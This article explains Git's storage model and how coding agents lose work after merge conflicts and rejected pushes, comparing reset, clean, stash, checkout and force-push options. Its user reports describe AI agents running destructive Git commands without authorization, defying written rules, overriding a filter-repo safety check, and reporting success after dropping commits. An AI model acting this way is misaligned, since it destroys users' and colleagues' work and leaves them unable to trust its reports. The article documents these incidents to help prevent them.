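# Coding agents that force-push or discard work after merge conflicts

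## How Git stores work and when it is lost for good

Most software projects use Git to record changes to their files and combine the work of several people. Coding agents run Git commands for their users, and sometimes a command fails because two people have changed the same line, the server has rejected an upload, or a file contains edits that the agent did not make. Users have reported agents that responded by discarding uncommitted work or overwriting a branch shared with colleagues. The harm depends largely on where the work was, because Git keeps some kinds of work for weeks after deletion and never had a copy of others.

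A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project, with or without a person approving each step. The harness is the program that gives the model its task, runs its commands and applies the permission settings.

### Where the work is

A Git repository can hold a file's contents in three places. The working tree is the project's files as they currently are on disk. The index, or staging area, lists the file contents that will go into the next commit, and `git add` puts a file's current contents there. A commit is a record of the whole project at one moment, with a message, an author and a pointer to the commit or commits before it. A commit can't be changed once it is made, so commands that appear to edit one write a new commit and leave the old one in place.

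Uncommitted work is any work that isn't in a commit. It includes untracked files, which haven't been added to Git; unstaged edits, which exist only in the working tree; and staged edits, which are also in the index. Staging an edit with `git add` copies the file's contents into Git's object store, a folder inside the repository where Git also keeps its commits, so the store has a copy of staged edits but not of unstaged ones.

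A branch is a movable name for one commit. When someone commits on the branch `main`, the name moves to the new commit. HEAD points to the commit the user is working on, usually through a branch. If a branch moves away from a commit and no other name leads to it, the commit stays in the object store for a while. During that time, the user can usually still find it through the reflog, the repository's own record of the commits its branches and HEAD have pointed to. Eventually, routine garbage collection deletes the commit, according to Git's manual page for `checkout`.

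A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a server. `git fetch` downloads new commits from it, and `git pull` downloads them and combines them with the local branch. According to Git's manual, `git push` updates branches on the remote from the local repository and sends whatever data the remote lacks. A shared branch is a branch on the remote that other people or agents also use. Each of them normally has a full copy of the repository on their own machine, called a clone.

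### One example, with a conflict in it

All the commands below use the same small project as an example. A colleague has added two commits, B and C, to its shared branch, `main`. In the user's clone, the agent has added a commit D on top of the older commit A. The user also has uncommitted work in the same folder.

```
remote main:     A---B---C      B and C by the colleague
local main:      A---D          D by the agent

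report.py        unstaged edit by the user
login.py         staged edit by the user
notes.txt        untracked file by the user
```

If the agent now runs a plain `git push`, the server rejects it because the remote `main` contains two commits, B and C, that are not in D's history. The agent first has to bring them into its local branch, usually in one of two ways. The first is to run `git merge origin/main`, where `origin/main` is Git's local record of where the remote `main` stood at the last fetch. This applies the changes from B and C to the agent's version and records the result in a new commit M, whose parents are D and C.

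```
A---B---C
 \       \
  D-------M
```

`git rebase origin/main` instead makes a copy of D on top of C. The history becomes A-B-C-D′, where D′ contains the same change as D but has a new identifier. The old D still exists, but it is no longer part of the branch's history.

Both can run into a merge conflict, the state in which Git cannot combine two sets of changes and asks for a decision. Say that the file `settings.py` contained the line `timeout = 30` in commit A, that the agent raised the value to 60 in D, and that the colleague lowered it to 10 in C. Git cannot know which is right, so the merge stops and leaves this in the file:

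```
<<<<<<< HEAD
timeout = 60
=======
timeout = 10
>>>>>>> origin/main
```

The line above the row of equals signs comes from D and the one below it from C. By default, the markers leave out the original value, so nobody can tell from the file alone whether the agent raised the timeout or the colleague cut it. The `merge.conflictStyle` setting can add the original text between the two.

While the conflict lasts, HEAD stays at D. According to Git's manual page for `merge`, the index holds up to three versions of the conflicted file (the common ancestor's, D's and C's), and Git has already written the cleanly merged files to the working tree. The folder now contains the colleague's changes, the user's own edits and the conflict markers, so it is easy to mistake the user's edits for part of the merge's output. Commits A, B, C and D are all intact. Only uncommitted work is at risk, including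 any edits already made to resolve the conflict.

The options `--ours` and `--theirs` swap meanings between a merge and a rebase. In a merge, `git checkout --ours settings.py` takes the agent's local version and `--theirs` takes the colleague's. In a rebase, `--ours` takes the colleague's version and `--theirs` takes the agent's, because Git treats the remote's history as canonical and the local commits as contributions to it. Someone who resolves a rebase by keeping "ours" to protect the local work therefore discards it.

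In the example as it stands, though, the merge would not start, because the user has a staged edit to `login.py`. `git merge` aborts, with narrow exceptions, whenever the index differs from HEAD, so that unrelated changes do not end up in the merge commit. It also stops if any uncommitted edit overlaps with a file that the merge may need to update. The agent could make the index match HEAD without losing the edit by committing it, setting it aside with `git stash`, or unstaging it with a plain `git reset`, which leaves the file on disk unchanged. `git reset --hard` also makes the index match HEAD, but it deletes the edit.

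### What makes a loss irreversible

A destructive command removes work from the place where its owner would look for it, even if a copy survives. A loss is irreversible when nobody involved can undo it with the copies, knowledge and time they have, so irreversibility depends more on the situation than on the command. For example, a force push makes the remote branch point to the sender's commit, even if this drops commits already there. It may be a nuisance on the day it happens, when the colleague's laptop still holds B and C. The same push is irreversible if nobody asks where the new timeout went until some months later, after the colleague has wiped the laptop and the server has cleared out its unused commits.

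Four outcomes are worth keeping apart, since public complaints about agents tend to put them all under "deleted my work".

Sometimes the content is destroyed, meaning no copy exists in the repository or anywhere else. `git reset --hard` does this to the user's unstaged edit to `report.py`, unless the editor or a backup program kept a copy.

Git sometimes still stores work that appears to be gone. If the agent moves `main` back to A, commit D disappears from the branch and from the project's visible history, and a user who has never heard of the reflog will reasonably believe that it no longer exists. Whether the loss is permanent depends on whether someone involved knows how to recover the commit.

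Work can also go missing without anyone noticing while Git can still recover it. The blog post *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* (jpaul.me) opens with an example. The author asked an agent to clean up a branch's history before a review. The agent ran `git reset --hard`, dropped a commit from an hour before, and reported success. This is one person's account, told to introduce a lesson, and it involved no merge conflict or rejected push. The author happened to check the log, noticed the commit was missing, and repaired the loss in seconds. If he had trusted the agent's report, the commit would have stayed in the repository until garbage collection permanently deleted it.

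Some effects lie outside the repository. If a server deploys every new version of the shared `main` to customers, a force push of D puts a version without the colleague's two commits into service. Someone can point the branch back to C within a minute, but that doesn't undo the requests the wrong version has already handled. The same blog post gives the example of a faulty database migration, where undoing the commit rolls back the code but leaves the damaged rows. Similarly, other people may have copied a password from a shared commit before anyone removes it.

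### What each command does to the example

The least destructive way out of a conflict is `git merge --abort`, which gives up the merge and tries to restore the state before it. Suppose the user unstages `login.py`, so that the merge can start, and it stops at the conflict in `settings.py`. Aborting then returns `settings.py` to D's version, discarding any partly written resolution, and removes the colleague's changes from the other files. It leaves the user's two unstaged edits and `notes.txt` alone.

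The manual page warns that `git merge --abort` sometimes cannot reconstruct uncommitted changes that were present when the merge began, especially if someone modified them further during the merge. It also warns that starting a merge with such changes "may leave you in a state that is hard to back out of". This warning once covered all uncommitted changes, but Matthieu Moy narrowed it to "non-trivial" ones. He explained in the commit message that aborting works in many cases and that users value being able to merge with unfinished edits in place.

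Aborting a merge can remove a user's uncommitted work from the disk. `git merge --abort` is in most cases the same operation as `git reset --merge`. According to Git's manual page for `reset`, this keeps edits that exist only in the working tree but reverts edits in the index. An agent resolving a conflict may run `git add -A`, a common habit that stages everything in the folder, including the user's edits to `report.py` and `login.py` and the file `notes.txt`. If the agent then aborts to restore the state before the merge, both edits and `notes.txt` disappear from the disk, even though the user ran no command. Their contents survive in the object store only because `git add` put them there.

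`git reset --hard` makes the working tree and the index match a commit. It uses HEAD by default, so the conflict disappears, D stays on the branch, and both of the user's edits are discarded. Git keeps no copy of the unstaged edit, but the contents of the staged one remain in the object store. The untracked file usually stays where it is, though according to the manual page the command may overwrite untracked files. If the agent runs `git reset --hard origin/main`, which makes the local branch identical to the remote one, the command also removes D from the branch and, if the colleague's commits include a file called `notes.txt`, replaces the user's file with the colleague's.

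The Git manual recommends `git reset --hard` for backing out of a conflicted pull because it "clears the mess from the index file and the working tree". This is sound advice in the manual's example, where the user has no other edits. In the next example, the folder does contain other edits, so the manual advises against `--hard`, which would discard them, and uses `--merge` instead. The right option depends on whether the folder contains other edits, which `git status` shows.

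Another common use of `git reset --hard` is to move a branch to a different commit, and `git reset --keep` is a safer way to do this. It updates the files that differ between the two commits, but if any of those files has uncommitted edits, it stops and changes nothing. adamj.eu's *Git*, a blog post by a Git book author, gives an example in which the latest commit changed `cloud.svg` and there are uncommitted edits in `rainbow.svg`. Undoing the commit with `--hard` also discards the edits to `rainbow.svg`, while `--keep` preserves them. The post recommends using `--keep` by default. The case for it is stronger when an agent shares a folder with a person, because the agent often has no way of knowing which edits the person cares about.

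The three forms of `reset` compare as follows when they move a branch from one commit to another, according to the manual's tables.

| State of the file | `--hard` | `--merge` | `--keep` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstaged edit, file the same in both commits | Edit gone | Edit kept | Edit kept |
| Unstaged edit, file different in the two commits | Edit gone | Stops, changes nothing | Stops, changes nothing |
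| Staged edit, file the same in both commits | Edit gone | Edit gone | Edit kept on disk, no longer staged |
| Staged edit, file different in the two commits | Edit gone | Edit gone | Stops, changes nothing |
| Unresolved merge conflict | Replaced by the target's version | Replaced by the target's version | Stops, changes nothing |

The last row shows why `--keep` cannot replace `--hard` everywhere. It does not work during a conflict, so an agent must first abort the merge. It also does not protect commits. `git reset --keep origin/main` takes D off the branch just as `--hard` does. It also resets the index, so a user who staged one version of a file and then kept editing still has the later version on disk but loses the earlier one from the index.

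Restoring a single file leaves other files unchanged but can destroy uncommitted edits to that file. `git checkout report.py`, or the newer `git restore report.py`, replaces the file on disk with the version in the index. The user's unstaged edit is lost, and no copy exists. The same command has no effect on `login.py`, because the index already contains the user's edit. If the agent names a commit, as in `git checkout HEAD login.py`, Git replaces the staged version too. Restoring a file with an unresolved conflict fails unless the agent adds `-f` or chooses one side of the conflict.

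`git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders, here `notes.txt`. Git never had a copy, so it can't recover them. With default settings, `git clean` deletes nothing without `-f` ("force"), so the flag is little evidence of the intentions of whoever types it. According to Git's manual page for `clean`, `-n` lists what the command would delete without deleting anything. Adding `-x` also deletes ignored files, which the project has told Git to leave out. The manual suggests this option for removing build products, which a computer can make again, but developers also keep local settings and passwords in ignored files, and those can't be regenerated.

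`git stash` saves uncommitted edits and returns the files to the state of HEAD. In the example, it would save the edits to `report.py` and `login.py` but leave `notes.txt` in place unless the command included `-u`. According to Git's manual page for `stash`, the saved entry is a commit, with a second commit attached that records the index. `git stash pop` restores the edits and deletes the entry, unless the edits conflict with what has changed since. In that case, Git keeps the entry, and the user must resolve the conflict by hand and then run `git stash drop`. An agent that resolves the conflict in favour of the colleague's version and then drops the entry has followed the documented procedure but removed the last listed copy of the user's edits. According to the manual page, dropped entries can't be recovered through "the normal safety mechanisms", but the page gives a command that may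 still find them among the leftover objects.

`git branch -D` deletes a branch even if no other branch contains its commits. Git does not delete the branch that is checked out, so the agent in the example would first have to switch to another branch, perhaps a new one that starts at C, and then run `git branch -D main`. After that, no name leads to D, but D remains until garbage collection, and HEAD's reflog lists it because HEAD pointed to D when the agent made the commit.

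`git push --force` changes the shared branch but not the user's files or local branch. It makes the remote `main` point to D, so the shared history becomes A-D and no longer includes B and C. The colleague's clone has both commits, but if the colleague is another agent that worked on a temporary cloud machine, that clone may have been deleted with the machine an hour after the push. The user's clone has them only if the agent fetched them. An agent that force-pushed straight after the rejection never did, since a rejected push downloads nothing. The server may keep the dropped commits for a time, but the user often has no direct access to its storage. Safer forms of the command first check whether the remote branch has moved.

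| Command | What it removes in the example | Does a copy survive? |
|---|---|---|
| `git merge --abort` | The unfinished merge and any resolution typed so far; also any edit staged since the merge began | Staged edits: yes, as leftover objects. Unstaged resolution: no |
| `git reset --hard` | The edits to `report.py` and `login.py`; sometimes an untracked file in the way | `login.py` (staged): yes, as a leftover object. `report.py` and an overwritten untracked file: no |
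| `git reset --hard origin/main` | The same, and commit D from the local branch | D: yes, through the reflog. Otherwise as above |
| `git checkout report.py` or `git restore report.py` | The unstaged edit to that file | No |
| `git checkout HEAD login.py` | The staged edit to that file | Yes, as a leftover object |
| `git clean -fd` | `notes.txt` and any untracked folders | No |
| `git stash drop`, after `git stash` | The saved edits to `report.py` and `login.py` | Yes, as an unlisted commit, until garbage collection |
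| `git branch -D main`, after a switch to another branch | The name that leads to D | Yes, through HEAD's reflog, until garbage collection |
| `git push --force` | B and C from the remote `main` | Yes in the colleague's clone, and in the user's if the agent had fetched; on the server perhaps, for a time |

"No" in the last column means that Git has no copy of the work. An editor's local history, a backup program or a harness that takes snapshots may still have one.

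### Whether Git ever loses anything

Experienced users often tell beginners that it is nearly impossible to lose work in Git. Atlassian, a company that makes software for developers, writes in a post that "Nothing is ever lost." The post also quotes a colleague of the author, who said that Git tracks every change and stores it in the reflog.

Commits that disappear from a branch's history can usually be recovered. In the post's example, accidentally deleting a line while rearranging four commits removes one of them from the history. Its identifier is still in the reflog, and one command brings it back. The same applies to commit D in the running example after a hard reset or a deleted branch. The reflog keeps these entries for 30 days by default, according to adamj.eu, and each clone has its own. A fresh clone starts with an empty reflog, as jpaul.me points out, so an agent that deletes a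 broken repository's folder and clones it again loses the means of recovering those commits.

The claim is false for edits that nobody staged or committed. Git stores changes when someone runs `git add`, `git commit` or `git stash`, and it does not track edits made between those commands. The reflog records only movements of branches and HEAD, and a change to `report.py` moves neither. The Atlassian post itself mentions that `git reset --hard` deletes local modifications, and its last recovery method is for users who "only staged" their changes.

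Git can recover changes that were staged but never committed, because `git add` writes the file's contents to the object store. In Atlassian's example, the user stages a file, runs `git reset --hard`, lists the newest files in the object store by date, and reads the lost contents out of one of them. The method is awkward, few people in a panic would know to try it, and it recovers the file only as it was at the last `git add`, without any later edits. According to adamj.eu, Git provides no way to recover uncommitted changes, and according to jpaul.me, there is no object to recover because nobody committed anything. Both are right about unstaged edits but too pessimistic about staged ones.

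Routine Git commands can also destroy work for good. By default, merging or switching branches silently overwrites an ignored file if the incoming version has a file at the same path. For example, if the project ignored `notes.txt` but the colleague had committed a file with that name anyway, `git merge` would replace the user's notes without a conflict or prompt, and Git would keep no copy. The `--no-overwrite-ignore` option makes Git abort instead.

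## Discarding local work to get past a conflict

Git normally refuses to start a merge that would overwrite uncommitted work, although ignored files are an exception. The refusal leaves the agent with an unfinished task and a list of files blocking the merge, and it can clear the error by deleting the user's edits. Work can also be lost after the merge has started, if the agent resolves a conflict by discarding one side's changes.

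### Clearing edits so that the merge can start

Suppose the user of the example project asks the agent to bring `main` up to date. The user has unstaged `login.py`, so nothing in the index blocks the merge, but the colleague's commit C also changes `report.py`, where the user has an unfinished edit. It takes four steps to lose that edit:

1. The agent runs `git fetch` and then `git merge origin/main`. Git stops before changing any file. The error message names `report.py` and advises the user to commit the changes or stash them.
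2. The agent runs `git reset --hard`. This deletes the edit to `report.py`, and also the edit to `login.py`, which was never in the way.
3. The agent runs the merge again, settles the conflict over the timeout in `settings.py` and commits the result.
4. The agent reports that the branch is up to date, which is true.

Nothing afterwards shows that the user's edits were lost. `git status` shows a clean working tree, and the merge commit correctly combines D with the colleague's commits. Because the edits were never committed, comparing commits won't reveal the loss.

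`git rebase` is stricter than `git merge`. It refuses to start if any tracked file has an uncommitted edit, even one that no incoming commit touches, so an agent that updates branches by rebasing hits this error more often. The `--autostash` option sets the edits aside first and puts them back at the end. Untracked files can block a merge too. If C had added a file called `notes.txt`, Git would stop with a message to move or remove the existing one. Renaming it would be enough. `git clean -fd` also gets past the error, but it deletes the other untracked files in the folder.

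Stashing the edits is the careful choice, but it may only postpone the conflict until the agent restores them. In March 2026, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, said this had happened "a few times" with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent stashed the uncommitted work and then ran a bulk text replacement that changed far too many files. When it restored the stash, there were many conflicts and the program no longer ran. The agent decided that it couldn't fix the problem and ran `git reset --hard`. The commenter's written instructions had forbidden both the stash and the bulk replacement. This is one person's recollection, with no log, but it is one of the few public accounts in which a conflict comes directly before the reset. Less work may have been lost than it seemed, because Git keeps the stash entry when a restore ends in a conflict, and a hard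 reset doesn't delete it.

### Resetting to the remote version

Suppose the merge has started and `settings.py` contains conflict markers. The agent could edit the file, or run `git merge --abort` and ask which timeout is right. If it runs `git reset --hard origin/main` instead, the conflict ends because only the colleague's side is left, and `git status` shows that the branch is up to date. The reset discards D, any other unpushed commits, and the user's uncommitted edits.

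The guide *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters* lists this as something Claude Code does during merge conflicts, but it cites no case and advertises a package of safety scripts for the problem. The sequence is plausible, and each step works as described, but the guide is weak evidence that it happens often.

During a rebase, `git rebase --skip` can have much the same effect on commits. It leaves out the commit that caused the conflict and continues with the next one. D is the only local commit in the example, so skipping it leaves the branch identical to the remote branch. The option's name suggests that it skips only the conflict, and an agent that reads it that way drops its own change or the user's.

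### Keeping one side of a file

An agent can also finish the merge properly and still lose work. Suppose the colleague's commit C also raised `retries`, a setting further down in `settings.py`, from 3 to 5. Nobody else touched that line, so Git writes the 5 to the file on disk without a conflict, and only the timeout needs a decision. The agent resolves it with `git checkout --ours settings.py`, which replaces the whole file with D's version and returns `retries` to 3.

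```
                          timeout     retries
A   common ancestor          30          3
D   agent                    60          3
C   colleague                10          5

after checkout --ours        60          3
after merge -X ours          60          5
```

The colleague's change to `retries` is gone, although it didn't conflict with any local change. `git merge -X ours` would have done less harm, because it prefers the local side only where lines conflict. The similarly named `git merge -s ours` does more harm, because it discards all the colleague's changes in every file and still records a merge.

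This kind of loss is hard to notice later. The merge commit has C as a parent, so Git treats the colleague's work as merged and won't bring the 5 back in the next merge. A colleague who looks for the change with `git log settings.py` may not find it, because the merged file is identical to D's version and Git by default then follows only D's side of the history, omitting C. C is still intact, and `git log --full-history settings.py` lists it.

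The two labels swap in a rebase, so the same `--ours` would have discarded the agent's timeout. "Ours" always means the version at HEAD. A merge leaves HEAD at D, but a rebase first moves it to C and then applies D on top. When `settings.py` conflicts, the upper half of the conflict block therefore contains the colleague's 10 and the lower half contains the agent's 60. If the agent takes "ours", D has no changes left, and Git omits the empty commit from the new history.

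`git pull` can merge or rebase, depending on a setting. "Ours" means the local work in a merge but the upstream work in a rebase, so an agent that runs `git pull` and keeps "ours" can preserve the local work on one computer and discard it on another. Restoring a stash can cause the same mistake, because the user's stashed edits are then "theirs". Reading both sides of the conflict is safer than relying on the labels.

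### What users have reported

Most public reports of agents discarding work don't begin with a merge conflict. Often the user's edits were in the way of something else, and sometimes they weren't in the way of anything.

Jeff Kelling filed issue 17190 on Anthropic's public GitHub issue list for Claude Code in January 2026, according to StudioMeyer's beginner tutorial *Safe AI rollback, never let Claude run git reset --hard for you*. Claude Code had run `git reset --hard` and deleted hours of uncommitted work. The tutorial attributes this to a vague request to "undo" something. Yurukusa instead writes in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* that the developer had asked to see the previous version of a file for comparison, and lost four to six hours of changes across several files. If so, the developer had not asked for anything to be changed, let alone undone. Neither account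 mentions a merge conflict.

Both accounts treat `git checkout` on the single file as the safe alternative. It would have left the other files unchanged, but Wizard Zines' *git mistakes cant fix* lists it among the commands that throw away uncommitted work. `git show HEAD~1:report.py` prints the version from one commit earlier and changes nothing on disk.

In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes asking for the right syntax to help a colleague with a Git problem. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor 0.48.8, gave the correct `git fetch` command, but then reset the user's own project and deleted hours of work. Auto-run, the setting that lets the agent run commands without asking, was on. The user recalled once writing an instruction in the settings against destructive commands, and found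 that the text box for it had disappeared.

In two other Cursor reports, uncommitted work was in the way of a clean commit. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user pasted the output of `git status` into the chat and told the agent not to commit certain files. This required no action, because Git commits only what someone has staged. But the agent ran `git restore` on the files, which deleted several new entries from a bibliography, `Biblio/ref.bib`. The user found no copy in Git or in Cursor's own history. They were using Cursor 2.3.35 with the model set to "Auto", which lets Cursor choose the model. By default, the output of `git status` includes a hint to use `git restore` to discard changes, which may have influenced the agent if the user pasted the output in full.

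Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent had removed the edits and said that it sometimes runs destructive Git commands, which they called a known issue. They disagreed with a commenter in the thread who argued that this wasn't a bug because the command had executed successfully. They advised the user to turn off auto-run and to commit or stash before giving the agent any Git task. They also suggested a written rule against such commands, but said it was no guarantee. The staff reply makes this one of the better supported cases, though no merge conflict was involved.

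The other report, *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, is about Cursor's own model. The user asked for a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch) containing only the interface changes. The agent did not preserve the rest of the uncommitted work, which was about three quarters of what the conversation had produced. A staff member called the request "totally valid" and wrote that the model should have stashed the other changes or made a backup branch first.

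Requests to tidy up a branch put committed work at risk. In October 2025, a developer asked an agent to clean up a feature branch before merging it. The agent copied some commits across one at a time (cherry-picking) and skipped others. This caused conflicts throughout the code and broke the application, and the developer needed more than four hours and several million tokens to fix the problems. An agent can do this kind of damage by leaving out commits without saying which, even if it deletes none.

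Backups inside the same repository don't always help. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a case without a merge conflict, in which Claude Code ran `git filter-repo` and overrode its safety check. The tool rewrites a repository's whole history, and only 7 of about 32 commits remained. The agent had made a backup branch, but the tool rewrote that too. The author, who also blames his own mistakes, recovered the code from Claude Code's logs.

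Of the Cursor reports, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* comes closest to describing a merge conflict, though the conflict arose outside Git. It concerns version 3.13.10, built in July 2026. An agent had started several subagents, helpers that work in parallel, in a folder with uncommitted work, and they overwrote one another's files. The attempt to recover through Git then cleared local changes, and the agent began to regenerate the lost work without asking the user. Git would have reported overlapping edits as conflicts if the subagents had worked on separate branches, but in a shared folder the last subagent to save replaces the other's version.

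Two users reported losing three days of work. *Cursor use Git to revert your work w/o confirmation* describes a feature that the user started on a Friday night and hadn't committed because it was incomplete. The user had auto-run on but expected to be able to roll back whatever the agent did. According to Yurukusa, the project's instructions in Claude Code issue 22638 said never to run `git stash drop`, and the agent ran it anyway. Yurukusa writes that the work was permanently deleted, which may be too pessimistic, since a dropped stash can often be recovered for a while.

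There is less evidence for several other Claude Code reports. In *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset*, Zhang writes only one sentence about issue 7232, reporting that Claude assured the user that `git reset --hard` was safe, then ran it without authorization and destroyed hours of work. Issue 8072, about code revisions that were repeatedly reverted, is covered in only a few words. Both predate issue 17190. Zhang doesn't mention a model, request or merge conflict for either, and the article isn't reliable on every technical point, since it recommends a `pre-reset` hook (a script that would run before each reset) that Git doesn't have. *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters* is just as brief on issue 37888, in which a user lost manual edits to more than 30 files through `git checkout` or `git restore`.

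*Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, describes three more users who reported between April 25 and May 8, 2026, that Claude Code had destroyed uncommitted work with Git commands. They used Windows and macOS and different versions of the program, so a single faulty release is an unlikely cause. The number of reports isn't evidence about merge conflicts. Yurukusa also offers safety tools for Claude Code, some of them free, and so has a reason to collect such cases and make them look as bad as possible. The cases may still be true, but the original reports are better evidence than yurukusa's retellings.

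### Losses that the agent did not cause

A reset that happens while an agent is running may come from another program. On March 29, mthwsjc_ (2026) posted issue 40710 to Hacker News under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. The user who filed the issue had found that something reset the project to the remote version every ten minutes, destroying uncommitted edits each time, and concluded that Claude Code was doing it in the background.

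The reflog contained more than 95 such resets. The author had also checked the running processes every tenth of a second and seen no `git` process, so the resets seemed to come from code inside Claude Code. A day later, the blog post *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* repeated the claim as fact and criticised the supposed design. By then, another commenter, Jarred, had already replied that Claude Code contains no code that starts this command. He guessed that the developer had asked Claude to refresh the repository on a schedule.

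Both explanations were wrong. The author later traced the resets to his own tool, which he was testing on the same computer. As Zhang explains, it used GitPython, a library for controlling Git from Python programs, to hard-reset the folder at regular intervals. The process check probably found nothing because Git commands can finish in less than a tenth of a second, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out. Zhang suggests instead that such libraries don't start the `git` program, but GitPython does start it for a reset. The reflog correctly recorded when HEAD was reset and to which commit, but not which program did it.

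Razumovskiy's case is harder to settle. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (2026), he reports that all uncommitted changes, across 45 files, vanished on March 28, two and a half hours into a session with Cursor 2.6.21. According to the logs, the agent was only reading code at the time, to investigate an unrelated bug. It had run no terminal command, and there was no merge conflict. The stash dates from 22:05:10 and the reset from one second later. A single command may have produced both, since `git stash` includes such a reset.

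Cursor's staff wrote that an internal editor operation appeared to have run the commands without prompting. They ruled out the editor's snapshots, which don't use Git, but had not identified the trigger when the exchange ended. Razumovskiy had asked Cursor's agent to collect the evidence, so his account depends partly on the product under investigation. However, the Git records he provided are specific and consistent with each other. Someone had dropped the stash before staff asked about it, but its commit was still in Git's object store, with all 45 files.

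The agent did contribute to the risk by working on in the clean folder without noticing that the earlier changes were gone. Whatever had created the stash, new edits on top of the old versions would have made it harder to restore.

Several agents sharing a repository can also cause a failure that no single command explains. In *claude code ate my repo*, 876 committed files suddenly appeared as untracked. The author traced this to ten Claude Code sessions that had corrupted the shared index and to scripts he had set up. The files were still on disk, so the title overstates the loss.

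### Conflicts that agents resolve well

Agents also resolve many conflicts without losing anything, but users have little reason to report those cases. Willison (2026), in *Changes to Using Git with coding agents*, part of a guide for programmers, recommends the prompt "Sort out this git mess for me" and says he uses it surprisingly often. He writes that agents can handle "the most Byzantine of merge conflicts" by working out what the new code is meant to do and how to combine the two sides. In his example, an agent repaired a cherry-pick that had failed with a conflict. This is the judgment of one experienced user, who can recognise a bad merge that a beginner giving the same prompt may miss.

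Since March 2026, GitHub users have been able to ask Copilot, the company's coding agent, in a comment to merge `main` into a branch and resolve the conflicts, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests*. Copilot does this in its own cloud environment, checks that the build and tests still pass, and pushes the result. Running in the cloud removes one of the dangers, because a reset there can't affect the user's unfinished edits on another computer. The announcement gives no success rate.

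It doesn't prevent the agent from keeping one side of a file and dropping the other. Willison and GitHub both rely on automated tests to catch bad merges, and tests will catch many of them. But a merge that changes the number of retries in `settings.py` back to 3 will pass unless a test checks that number.

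## Force-pushing after a rejected push

An agent that force-pushes can remove commits that other people have already shared, whereas discarding edits in a local folder usually affects only that folder. Git normally rejects the ordinary push first, which serves as a warning.

### What a rejected push means

In the example project, the remote `main` is at A-B-C and the agent's local `main` is at A-D. According to Git's manual page for `push`, a branch by default accepts only fast-forward updates, in which the new commit descends from the branch's current commit. D descends from A but not from C, so pointing the remote branch at D would drop B and C. GitHub's *Dealing with non-fast-forward errors* shows the resulting error message, which explains that the push was rejected to prevent users from losing history and suggests merging the remote changes before pushing again.

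The user's own Git rejected this push, although people usually say the server did. Git read which commit `main` pointed to on the server and sent nothing because D was not a descendant of that commit. If a hook or setting on the server blocks a push, Git prints `remote rejected` instead, and no force option overrides that.

Git also prints a short reason in parentheses. `fetch first` means the remote branch points to a commit that the clone doesn't have. Usually somebody has pushed from elsewhere, perhaps a colleague, another agent, or the same user on a second computer. `non-fast-forward` means the clone has the remote's commit, but the local branch doesn't contain it. This happens when users rewrite a commit they have already pushed, or fetch a colleague's commits without merging them. The agent in the example sees `fetch first` because it has not fetched B and C, so it has never read the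 work in them.

The reason for a rejected push is easy to misread. In an invented example from Atlassian, Bob rebases his branch and tries to push. Git rejects the push with `fetch first`, because Alice has pushed in the meantime. Bob assumes that his rebase caused the rejection, forces the push and overwrites her work. His assumption is reasonable, since rebasing commits he had already pushed would have caused a rejection even without Alice's push, but Git would then have given `non-fast-forward` as the reason.

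### A lost update

In database terms, Bob's push is a lost update. Two writers start from the same version, and the second erases the first writer's change because they never saw it. In the running example, the colleague and the agent both start from A, and a force push of D erases B and C.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes why language-model agents are prone to overwriting changes they haven't seen. Whatever an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, so it keeps treating the old value as current until it reads again or something notifies it of the change. An agent may also work for minutes or hours between reading and writing, which gives others plenty of time to push. The paper calls a write that ignores what it replaces a blind write, and a force push fits that description.

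An ordinary push works more like optimistic concurrency control in databases, where everyone works without locks and the system checks at the end whether anything has changed. Lyu and colleagues found that this method makes agents redo a lot of work, because a failed check discards the whole task and the agent starts again. On ten workloads designed to produce conflicts, it used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another, and was slightly slower. A rejected push requires much less rework, because D is still intact and the agent only has to fetch B and C and combine them with it.

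There is also some evidence that agents can handle the information once they have it. Lyu and colleagues built a system that notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and lets the notified agent decide whether the change matters. An inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, judged this wrongly in only 5% of trials. A rejected push gives the agent less information because it doesn't include the colleague's changes, which the agent has to fetch and read.

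### Three ways to force the push

`git push --force` turns off the fast-forward check, so the remote `main` moves to D and drops B and C. The option applies to every branch the command pushes, so with some settings it can overwrite branches the agent wasn't working on.

The colleague's next `git fetch` prints `forced update` beside the branch name, which is easy to overlook. If the colleague pulls with a merge, Git combines D with their local `main`, which still contains B and C, and their next push restores both commits to the server. Pulling with a rebase can instead drop B and C from the colleague's local branch too, leaving them only in the reflog. This happens because the colleague's clone has a record that the remote `main` once pointed to C, so Git treats B and C as deliberately withdrawn.

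`git push --force-with-lease` forces the push only if the remote branch still matches `origin/main`, the clone's own record of it.

```
                             before a fetch    after git fetch
remote main                        C                  C
origin/main in the clone           A                  C
local main                         D                  D
```

Before a fetch, the clone's record points to A and the server's branch points to C. Because they differ, Git refuses the push with the reason `stale info`, and B and C are safe. After a fetch, both point to C, and the push goes through. It drops B and C as `--force` would have, because the fetch downloaded the two commits and updated the record but didn't add them to the agent's branch.

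The fetch can also happen automatically. Git's manual warns that `--force-with-lease` "interacts very badly" with anything that fetches in the background, because such a process "trivially" defeats the protection. The message of the commit that added this warning, *push* (Bjarmason, 2017), mentions that VS Code has a feature that fetches automatically. In an August 2026 post on Karakun's blog, a developer describes testing the option, which he had thought was safe, on a remote with commits that his branch didn't have. The push went through and discarded two of them. This was one person's test, but the result matches the manual's warning, and anyone with two clones can repeat it.

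A careful agent can also bypass the `--force-with-lease` check. Fetching is the right response to a `stale info` rejection, but after the fetch, the same command will succeed whether or not the agent has looked at what it downloaded.

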